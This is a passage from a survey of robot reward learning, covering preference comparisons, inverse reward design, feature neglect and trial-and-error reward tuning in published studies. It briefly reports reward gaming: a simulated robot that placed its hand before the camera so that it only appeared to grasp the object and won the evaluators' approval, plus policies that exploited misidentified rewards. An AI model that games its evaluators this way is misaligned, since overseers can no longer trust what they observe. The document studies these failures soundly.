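Designers often have a rough reward in mind even if they don't trust it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep that reward and learn a correction from comparisons:

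learned reward = prior reward + correction

The prior might be the negative distance from the gripper to the object. The model then needs to learn from the comparisons only where the prior differs from what the person wants. Across five simulated tasks, success averaged over training was 64% with PEBBLE and 78% with a prior that rewarded approaching the object and moving it to the target.

On a task where the arm unlocks a door, training on the priors alone never got beyond 60% success, while adding the correction raised it to 100%. Success reached 100% even when the prior's sign was reversed, so that it penalised the arm for approaching the object. But a program supplied up to 10,000 comparisons in these runs. With only a handful of comparisons, the prior would have more influence on the result, and any fault they didn't expose would remain in the reward.

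When Cao and colleagues cut the number of comparisons on a button-pressing task, PEBBLE's final success rate fell below 60% in the harder settings, but it stayed at 90% or more with a suitable prior. The most useful simple prior rewarded getting the gripper to the object, which is the first stage of the task, and sometimes did better than a prior that covered the whole task.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem than missing ones. With 10% of the answers reversed, the residual model did only slightly better than PEBBLE, and neither learned the task reliably. By the bit count, errors at this rate should only about double the number of answers needed, but that assumes the robot knows the error rate. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a mistake on an easy comparison almost no probability, so fitting one may distort the reward model considerably.

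Cao and colleagues' Franka experiment gives limited evidence about real-world data because they trained the policies in simulation before running them on the arm. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, and no person judged any of the rollouts. After 600,000 simulated steps, the arm picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 85% of trials with the residual model and in none with PEBBLE. For pushing, the success rates were 70% and 50%. At ten steps a second, a physical arm would take almost 17 hours to complete 600,000 steps.

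### Asking better in what way

A person comparing two rollouts may find each better in some respect. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot serving toast. In one rollout it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If one annotator minds the gripper more and another minds the drop more, their answers conflict, and a single overall reward has to average over the disagreement.

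Their method lets annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and say which rollout is better on each. A single reward model then scores rollouts on any quality named in text. The policy trains on all the recorded rollouts, good and bad, each labelled with its scores. At test time the designer conditions the policy on high scores, much as Amin and colleagues condition theirs on a positive advantage.

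For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall comparison because annotators watched each pair only once. Five answers can provide up to five bits of information, compared with at most one from an overall comparison, but they will usually provide less because a smooth rollout is often also careful.

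Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real Franka arm, using 20 rollouts per method and task. Unlike the Franka policies in the two previous studies, these policies learned from real rollouts and human judgements. The table compares the method with two others. One learned from overall comparisons and received about as many answers as the tested method, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have been impractical. The other imitated demonstrations and successful rollouts.

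| Task | Separate qualities | Overall comparisons | Imitating successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Serve toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The overall comparisons did much worse with a similar number of answers, so the advantage seems to come from what the annotators were asked. The experiments used a modest amount of data by the standards of this field, with 239 to 325 pairs of videos and 128 to 400 robot rollouts per task, plus up to 148 demonstrations.

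The annotators' criteria also changed during training. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. A reward fitted only to the early answers would have captured little of their preference about wrinkles, which didn't matter until the robot could fold.

Even with separate scores, the designer still decides how much each quality matters by choosing which scores to request. Torne and colleagues also discard the answer whenever an annotator calls two rollouts equal. This can lose useful information. In the drawer example, "equally good" would be strong evidence that any drawer will do.

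### Many rewards fit the same data

All these methods look for a reward that fits the data, but several may fit equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as when rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. It is dangerous when two rewards match on every recorded rollout but differ on behaviour the robot will discover later.

With very few examples, an irrelevant feature can match the labels by chance. Suppose a person labels ten rollouts as successes or failures, and the camera images contain 1,024 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so on average one will look like a perfect sign of success. With 20 labelled rollouts, the chance that at least one feature matches every label falls to about 0.1%.

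More data of the same kind doesn't help if a feature really does accompany success in the recordings. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons of the same kind, but policies trained on these models still did badly.

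| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. "Further back is better" therefore fitted the data about as well as "closer to the mouth is better", and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly associated with high reward in the recordings. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than any recorded arm, and it scored well above an arm that reached the target.

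The number of comparisons makes these datasets look more varied than they were, because 324 rollouts can form 52,326 pairs. Comparing every pair gives a reliable ranking of the 324 rollouts but adds no example of a spoon behind somebody's head. A few new rollouts that break the association may be more useful to a robotics laboratory than thousands of extra comparisons between old ones.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem. In one test with imperfect annotators, Tien and colleagues found that a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. They also penalised the policy for leaving the training data, the general approach that worked in *Correlated Proxies*, but this made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

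Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors to a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been on the right.

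### Wrong assumptions about the person

To interpret a demonstration, the robot also has to know what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap one. A robot that thinks they saw both will conclude that they like paying more. Freedman and colleagues call this *choice set misspecification*. If C is the set of options the robot believes the person had, and c is the one the person chose, the posterior is

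P(R | c, C) ∝ exp(βG(c)) / [sum of exp(βG(c′)) over all c′ in C] × P(R)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options and β = 1.

More demonstrations can make a robot more confident in the wrong reward if it misjudges which actions the operator could have taken. For example, an operator might demonstrate opening a drawer with a controller that allows only fast pulls. The robot considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, a gentle pull is worth 2 more than a fast pull, and under the other, force doesn't matter. If the robot wrongly assumes the operator could have pulled gently, one fast demonstration lowers the probability of the "gentle" reward from 50% to 19%, and three lower it to about 1%. A robot that knew about the controller would learn nothing about force and stay at 50%.

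Freedman and colleagues used small simulated grids to measure the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. The robot had to infer how much the person wanted to avoid lava and finish quickly, and its regret was measured against that of a robot that knew the person's true options. Median regret was zero for every kind of error tested, and average regret was close to zero when the person could give the best demonstration. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the person could not give the best demonstration and the robot also overlooked some of the poor options the person did have. That was about nine times the average when the robot considered all of the person's real options plus some imaginary ones.

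The reason is that the person may pick the best of several bad options, while the robot's list contains only better alternatives. The choice then looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, it concluded that the person was trying to walk through as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a broad list of options. This makes such an extreme error less likely, but it would not fix the error in the drawer example.

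People can also misjudge what they see. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human comparisons of short video clips. According to OpenAI, one robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. It appeared to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

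Random mistakes like those in the bit count partly cancel out as answers accumulate. The evaluators' mistake did not cancel out, because anyone watching from that camera would make it. The learned reward correctly predicted their answers, but they were judging whether the robot appeared to grasp. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, while a side view could have exposed it.

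### When the right feature is missing

Sometimes the intended reward is not among the candidates because it depends on something the robot doesn't measure. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy that also couldn't observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot could do the task without seeing the food, but it could not learn from comparisons why people disliked some rollouts.

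Corrections are open to the same error. If a person pushes the arm away from a mug, and the robot has no feature for the mug, it has to explain the push through another feature, such as speed or height. Bobu and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 and 2020. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the later work as jointly estimating the reward and how rational the person seems. If no known feature explains the push well, a low rationality estimate can signal that the robot should not draw strong conclusions from it.

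A person may also neglect a feature that the robot does measure. Merker and colleagues imagine someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't determine whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was too busy with the cup to show it.

Their model makes the ambiguity precise. Each feature i, such as distance to the laptop, has a value φᵢ, a weight θᵢ in the person's reward, and an attention level βᵢ. The probability that the person demonstrates rollout τ is proportional to

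exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Attention (β) and weight (θ) appear only as a product. If the product is near zero, the person may be indifferent to the laptop (θ near zero) or inattentive (β near zero), and the demonstrations look the same either way. More demonstrations given with the same lack of attention can't distinguish the two cases.

### A robot that asks about the laptop

Merker and colleagues' method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If a teacher always keeps the cup upright, its angle varies little, while distances to a laptop the teacher ignores vary widely. Because the threshold for wide variation differs between features, the researchers simulate teachers who attend to each feature and teachers who ignore it, and record the typical variance for each group. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every combination of neglected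 features. For example, if an observed variance is four times as likely under neglect as under attention, the probability of neglect rises from 50% to 80%.

With four features there are 16 combinations to consider, and with eight there are 256, so a language model first removes features that few people would care about in the task, such as the distance to a fork. People's demonstrations vary widely on features that don't matter to them, so this also keeps the robot from asking pointless questions.

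The robot then names the feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When learning the reward, the algorithm assumes the teacher paid close attention to that feature and little to the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones. Each set of demonstrations therefore mainly affects the weights of the features the teacher was probably attending to.

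In simulation, an arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person, and the reward depended on four features. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. When the teacher had ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about random features did, and nearly as well as a version with the missing feature specified. When the teacher had ignored two, the method still had an advantage, but its size depended on which two. Adding four irrelevant objects to the table did not remove the benefit, because the language model filtered them out.

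Neglecting a feature did not always matter. Rollouts that did well on the other three features often stayed at a good height above the table too, so the robot could use the learned reward to choose good rollouts even before it asked about height. The simulated teachers also matched the model's assumptions exactly, ignoring some features completely and following instructions perfectly.

The user study tested whether real people respond usefully to such explanations. Twelve participants guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. They knew to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed the motion that its current reward favoured. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave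 three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in every condition, for a total of 216 across the study.

The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved or worsened, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test rollouts. It improved by 0.021 on average when people received explanations. It worsened by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. The differences were statistically significant, but the gain with explanations was only about 2% of the range.

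Much of that gain depended on how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When it assumed that people paid equal attention to all features, the explained demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, much like those from the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation therefore helped mainly by indicating what the person was probably focusing on. This is an advantage because a robot that hasn't named a feature has no good reason to assume that the person focused on it.

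The explanations did affect people's behavior. Participants overwhelmingly reported focusing on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified its problem. But knowing which feature to demonstrate did not tell them how to make their preference clear, and they interpreted the request differently. Some kept the arm as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed what they considered a safe working distance, which could be closer than before. As a result, the average distance barely changed and the variation between participants grew.

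Merker and colleagues also expected explanations to reduce participants' workload and to be more popular, but found neither effect. Average workload was 26 on a 100-point scale with explanations and 28 in the other two conditions, which was not a significant difference. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching the robot said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

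The explanation in the user study always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test the detector on real people's demonstrations. The study also told participants that all four features mattered, so it couldn't show whether the robot would recognise when a person really doesn't care about a feature. Each demonstration took only about 16 seconds, so this is a quick way to ask about known features. But the robot can only ask about features on its list, so if the list omits the mug on top of the cabinet, the robot will never report uncertainty about it.

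## Can a robot treat the designer's reward as evidence of what is wanted?

A robot can treat the designer's reward as evidence of what is wanted if it knows which environments the designer had in mind. It can then work out which parts of the reward the designer had no reason to get right, and either avoid the situations those parts affect or ask about them. This approach needs no extra trials on hardware, but it takes a lot of simulated planning. It can also make the robot confident in the wrong reward if the designer tested a situation and missed what went wrong.

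### A reward written for a map without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer whose robot has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. The designer writes the reward with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later encounters lava, to which the reward assigns an arbitrary value, and may drive straight into it.

On a map of dirt and grass, a proxy with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as one without it, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe. Similarly, if the designer wrote a reward for opening any drawer when the cabinet had only one, that reward is no evidence that the owner doesn't care which drawer is open.

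*Inverse reward design* turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to high true return in the environment they considered. Let U(R̃, R) be the expected return, under a candidate true reward R, of a robot that follows the proxy R̃ in that environment. The probability that a designer who wants R writes R̃ is

P(R̃ | R) = exp(βU(R̃, R)) / Z(R)

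where β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Z(R) is the sum of exp(βU(R′, R)) over every proxy R′ the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R̃ | R) × P(R)

This has the same form as the rule for interpreting a demonstration, except that the person now chooses among reward functions instead of rollouts.

Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 for every cell it crosses, plus 2 more if the cell is grass. Under one candidate reward, lava is harmless and adds no penalty. Under the other, it is dangerous and adds a penalty of 20. The robot initially gives the second candidate a probability of 10%.

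| Map | Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if lava is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 dirt cells | −6 | −6 |
| Training | 4 grass cells | −12 | −12 |
| New | 8 dirt cells | −8 | −8 |
| New | 3 dirt cells, 1 lava cell | −4 | −24 |

On the training map, the designer could have written a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot over the dirt, or one that doesn't, which sends it over the grass. With β = 0.5, a designer has a 95% probability of choosing the first under either candidate. The probability that lava is dangerous therefore stays at 10%, even though the proxy doesn't penalise it.

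If the designer had instead written the same proxy for the new map, the robot should lower its probability that lava is dangerous from 10% to about 1 in 24,000. A designer who considered lava harmless would leave out the penalty 88% of the time, compared with 0.03% for one who considered it dangerous.

### Planning for the worst candidate

To choose a route across the new map, the robot could maximise the average reward over the two candidates. The lava route returns 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−24) = −6 on average and the dirt route returns −8, so the robot would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single average reward, which ignores the uncertainty the robot has just worked out.

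They instead draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward. In the example, the worst cases are −24 for the lava route and −8 for the dirt route, so the robot takes the dirt route. If lava turns out to be harmless, the robot gets 4 less reward than it would have on the lava route.

Worst-case planning needs a sensible zero point for rewards, because otherwise the planner's choice can depend on an arbitrary detail of the code. Suppose one candidate reward function scores route A 5 higher than route B, and the other scores B 1 higher than A. If the features give B a return of 0 under both candidates, A's worst case is −1 and the planner picks B. If they give A a return of 0 under both, B's worst case is −5 and the planner picks A. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from the training environment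 worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. It would go around an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it goes around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Thousands of plans for one posterior

Z(R) takes the longest to calculate because it covers every proxy the designer might have written. If a reward has four weights with ten possible values each, there are 10,000 proxies, and the robot has to work out how it would behave under each one. A planner in a simulator may do this quickly, but if each proxy required a 20-minute training run on a physical arm, the full set would take almost five months of continuous motion.

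Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. The first estimates Z(R) from a random sample of proxies. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over possible trajectories. The second shortcut is equivalent to running the robot on the proxy in the training environment, pretending that a person demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, and inferring a reward from those demonstrations.

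They tested both on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, inverse reward design with worst-case planning kept it off the lava far more reliably than following the proxy literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings during training but different readings on lava, which one of them identified as the target. The robot went to the cells that both sensors identified as the target.

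In a harder test, the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and no lava feature. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those readings. When the reward instead depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, every method did worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target, and the reward inference then used the wrong label.

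### What real designers gain

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested the same model of the designer with people recruited online, whereas no person designed a reward in the earlier experiments. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, but a change that improves the robot's behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate proxy reward for each environment, then combined the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods.

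Thirty people set rewards for a grid world, and 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-joint arm moving near a person and a vase. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one joint reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Treating the joint reward as evidence also improved it in the grid world, but separate design still did better.

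Designing a reward separately for each environment helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When all five were present, people still had to balance them all at once. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues also found a tradeoff between easy and informative environments. If many rewards produce the right behaviour in an environment, a designer can find one quickly, but the choice reveals little about what they want. The participants had an advantage over real designers because the screen showed them the trajectory their reward was supposed to produce. A designer who is unsure what good behaviour looks like might save less time.

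### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A finished proxy reward shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what this leaves out with a program that buys flights. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight in the training environment. Because she is satisfied with that choice, she does not notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.

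Their method asks her to choose between two reward functions that both lead to flawed choices. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, because the fare and inconvenience of the overnight flight are together as bad for her as paying at least $9. The program can infer that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

Asking the designer about inferior options can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. When a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of five proxies, the five possible answers provide at most 2.3 bits of information. A complete ranking has 120 possible outcomes and provides up to 6.9 bits. Mindermann and colleagues select each question for its expected information, as in active preference learning. Z(R) also takes little compute when the list is short, because it covers only the proxies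 on the list. The program can plan for a pool of 100 proxies before the designer answers any questions.

The program can also fix most of the reward and have the designer answer by setting the one or few remaining weights, perhaps with a slider, while watching how the behaviour changes.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on the flight task and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Longer lists did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further. A program simulated all the answers, so the experiments measured how many questions the method needs, but not how long a person would take to answer or how often they would answer wrongly.

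This approach can't solve the original lava problem. If the training environment has no lava, the lava weights of the proxies on the list don't affect the robot's behavior there, so the designer's answers reveal nothing about lava. The designer has to see a different environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects environments the robot encounters in use, asks the designer about them in batches, and has the robot plan cautiously in the meantime. On simulated 12-by-12 grids, the robot adapted quickly to new features, but only after encountering them.

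### Showing the designer the awkward cases first

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) observe that designers revise a reward whenever a new environment exposes a fault, and they look for such environments before deployment. Their robot accounts for future revisions and chooses the next environment to make the designer's response as informative as possible.

In each round, the designer provides a reward that works in the environments seen so far. The robot updates its posterior over true rewards, using the same likelihood as inverse reward design. It then samples possible environments and works out the best behaviour in each under many candidate rewards. As with comparisons, the most informative environment is one where the best behaviour differs between candidates, so the robot proposes one of these and the designer revises the reward for it. A map with lava between the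 robot and its target would rank highly, while another map of dirt and grass probably would not.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward combined six features, such as distance to other vehicles and deviation from a target speed. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than showing random environments or the most crowded ones. One environment the method chose was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

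Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan evaluated the rewards by counting violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the track. The rewards designed with the method's environments led to the fewest violations in held-out environments. The method also revealed faults that the violation count missed, such as cars that narrowly avoided a collision.

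The benefit is finding faults earlier, when a revision still takes little work. He and Dragan did not report whether the experts spent less time, and four rounds are too few to show whether the method would catch rare faults in a large project.

It also takes a lot of computation. With 500 candidate rewards and 100 possible environments, each round requires 50,000 plans. He and Dragan made this manageable with a simplified driving model that could solve many planning problems at once. They say that training a policy by reinforcement learning for every combination would be intractable.

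The method also depends on a realistic collection of environments. If none of them contains lava, the robot can't propose one that does. A designer who later thinks of a missing feature can add it, and the robot then reinterprets all the earlier proxies with that feature included. A proxy written before the designer thought of lava can therefore still provide evidence about grass.

### When the designer makes a mistake

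All these methods assume that the designer's reward works well in the environments where the designer tested it. In the lava example, suppose the designer tested the proxy on the new map but looked away as the robot crossed the lava. Inverse reward design would treat the proxy as nearly conclusive evidence that lava is harmless. A robot using it would make the same mistake as one that simply followed the proxy, and would also have no reason to ask the designer about lava.

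Lowering β makes the robot trust the designer's reward less. At β = 0.05, the probability it assigns to lava being dangerous would fall from 10% to about 6%, rather than to 1 in 24,000. But the robot would then also learn little from careful designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent and does not cover systematic ones, such as always forgetting about force.

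The candidate rewards also have to include something close to the true one. Most of these experiments used a weighted sum of known features. If the robot represents terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in an image, a weighted sum of the three is unlikely to capture a preference for dirt over grass and lava. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the assumed form was wrong. Their simulated designer cared about combinations of features, but the robot assumed each feature contributed separately. The robot became fairly certain about the reward but still did badly in new environments. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to stop asking questions unless the designer trusts the list of candidates.

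### When the person is wrong about the robot's world

Mechergui and Sreedharan raise the more basic objection that the designer may misunderstand how the robot's actions work. Inverse reward design predicts how the robot would behave under each proxy reward in the actual training environment, but the designer chose the proxy by predicting how the robot would behave in an imagined one.

One approach defines a person's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, such as never entering lava or sometimes reaching the target. The person finds a reward acceptable if every policy they expect it to produce meets these limits in the world as they picture it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it in the robot's actual world breaks a limit.

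The theorem is that in some cases no reward passes both tests. The proof uses the example of the supervisor who has mixed up two switches. Any reward that makes the robot press the safe switch looks wrong to the supervisor, so inferring the supervisor's "true" reward more accurately would not help.

The proof depends on the example's rule that only actions earn rewards. The robot can't act after reaching either end state, so the supervisor can reward pressing a switch but not reaching the safe state. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both worlds. The theorem shows that a single reward can fail, but not how often this happens. The problem seems most likely when designers reward a method, such as moving the gripper in a certain way, instead of the outcome they want.

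Mechergui and Sreedharan recover the person's expectations instead of assuming a single true reward. Their algorithm first solves the task in the world as the person pictures it. It treats states that no optimal policy visits there as possibly forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits as possible goals. The robot then looks for a policy in its actual world that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals. If it finds none, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, for instance "do I need to avoid this one?", and tries again.

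The algorithm was practical on small grids. Across five kinds of task, it needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, usually fewer than five, and took less than four minutes on average even on the largest grids. A simplified version of inverse reward design asked no questions and violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. That baseline did not calculate the posterior and worked directly from the lists of possible goals and forbidden states, so the comparison is little evidence of how the original method would have done.

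The algorithm guarantees that its policies meet the person's expectations only if the robot has correct models of both its actual world and the person's mistaken picture of it. A physical robot needs trials to learn the first model and conversations or further observation to learn the second. If the robot doesn't detect that the supervisor has mixed up the switches, it can't identify a conflict to ask about.

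### From grid maps to real vehicles

All the experiments with written rewards described so far ran in simulation, including those with the seven-joint arm and the car. Researchers have tested related methods in more realistic settings, but those methods learn from demonstrations.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the lava idea to a ground robot in a simulated 3D village. If the demonstrations leave the value of a terrain too uncertain, the method gives that terrain the lowest possible reward. The robot completely avoided dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios. The method produces one cautious reward before deployment, so the robot doesn't have to plan with many rewards as it drives.

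*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) describes real-world tests on a course of about 1.6 km with slopes and tall grass. The system learns a range of possible costs for each patch of ground and can plan using the average of the highest ones. Suppose nine of ten estimates give a patch a cost of 1 and the tenth gives it 21. The average is 3, but a planner that considers only the highest tenth would use 21.

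*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of caution with learned features for an off-road vehicle. The features come from large pretrained vision models, so nobody has to label terrain as grass or mud. The vehicle learns costs and speed limits from expert driving. Training pushes the speed limit towards zero on some of the ground the experts never crossed, which makes the vehicle more cautious on unfamiliar terrain. In hardware tests, the combination of filling in unseen parts of the map and accounting for risk reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased driving speed by 5%. These figures cover both changes, so they do not show how much caution about costs contributed.

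Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build on their earlier work on neglected features. Their robot arm keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated carefully, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and asks people to compare trajectories that differ on those. In simulation, this method beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, correcting the robot's starting assumptions improved the learned reward, as did telling people which features to focus on, and doing both worked better than either alone. The robot still chose from a list of features it had from the start.

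These systems need someone to record demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement learning project already has a written reward. Trying inverse reward design on a physical arm would therefore need little new human data. The harder requirement is a simulator that can predict how the arm would behave under thousands of other rewards, including in situations the designer never considered.

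## How are rewards revised by trial and error, and can language models do it?

Designers usually revise a reward by training a policy on it, watching what the policy does, changing the reward and training again. Language models can also do this, and in simulation the rewards they write often lead to higher-scoring policies than hand-written rewards. But a higher score is only an improvement if the score covers what the designer cares about. This process also takes so many training runs that most have to be done in simulation, and simulated runs can't reveal faults that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

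### One fault per training run

Suppose a designer first rewards an arm for getting close to the handle of the middle drawer. After training, the arm hovers beside the handle. The designer adds a reward for opening the drawer and trains again, and the arm yanks it open. The designer then adds a penalty for force, and after another round of training the arm barely touches the handle. Each fault takes a full training run to find, and many appear only once the robot is skilled enough to make them. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers sometimes call this process "graduate student descent", a joke about gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

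In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Designers can miss even simple mistakes this way. In a study for *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a simulated arm that had to open a cabinet, and revised them after looking at videos and learning curves. Two of the resulting rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

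### Rewards that suit one algorithm

When a policy improves after a change to the reward, the designer naturally concludes that the new reward is better. Booth and colleagues tested whether this conclusion still holds when the learning algorithm or its settings change. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. Its true return is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

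The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. In a second experiment, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

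| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

At τ = 0.07, two randomly chosen rewards keep the same order only slightly more than half the time. With one reward, agents were fed for about 24% of training steps when the discount factor was 0.8 and about 3% when it was 0.99. With a second reward, they were fed for an average of 232,055 out of a million steps under one algorithm and 107 under a different one.

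Many of the 5,196 rewards were probably poor, and their ranking depended largely on chance. That doesn't explain the second experiment, because all 107 rewards there had the right optimal policy, at least when food and water were close together. So a designer who tunes a drawer reward with one algorithm in a simulator, then switches to a more sample-efficient algorithm on the arm, can't assume that the winning reward is still the best and would need trials on the arm to check.

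### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants still shaped theirs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a later study of people tuning rewards, similarly found that 10 of 11 participants chose dense rewards.

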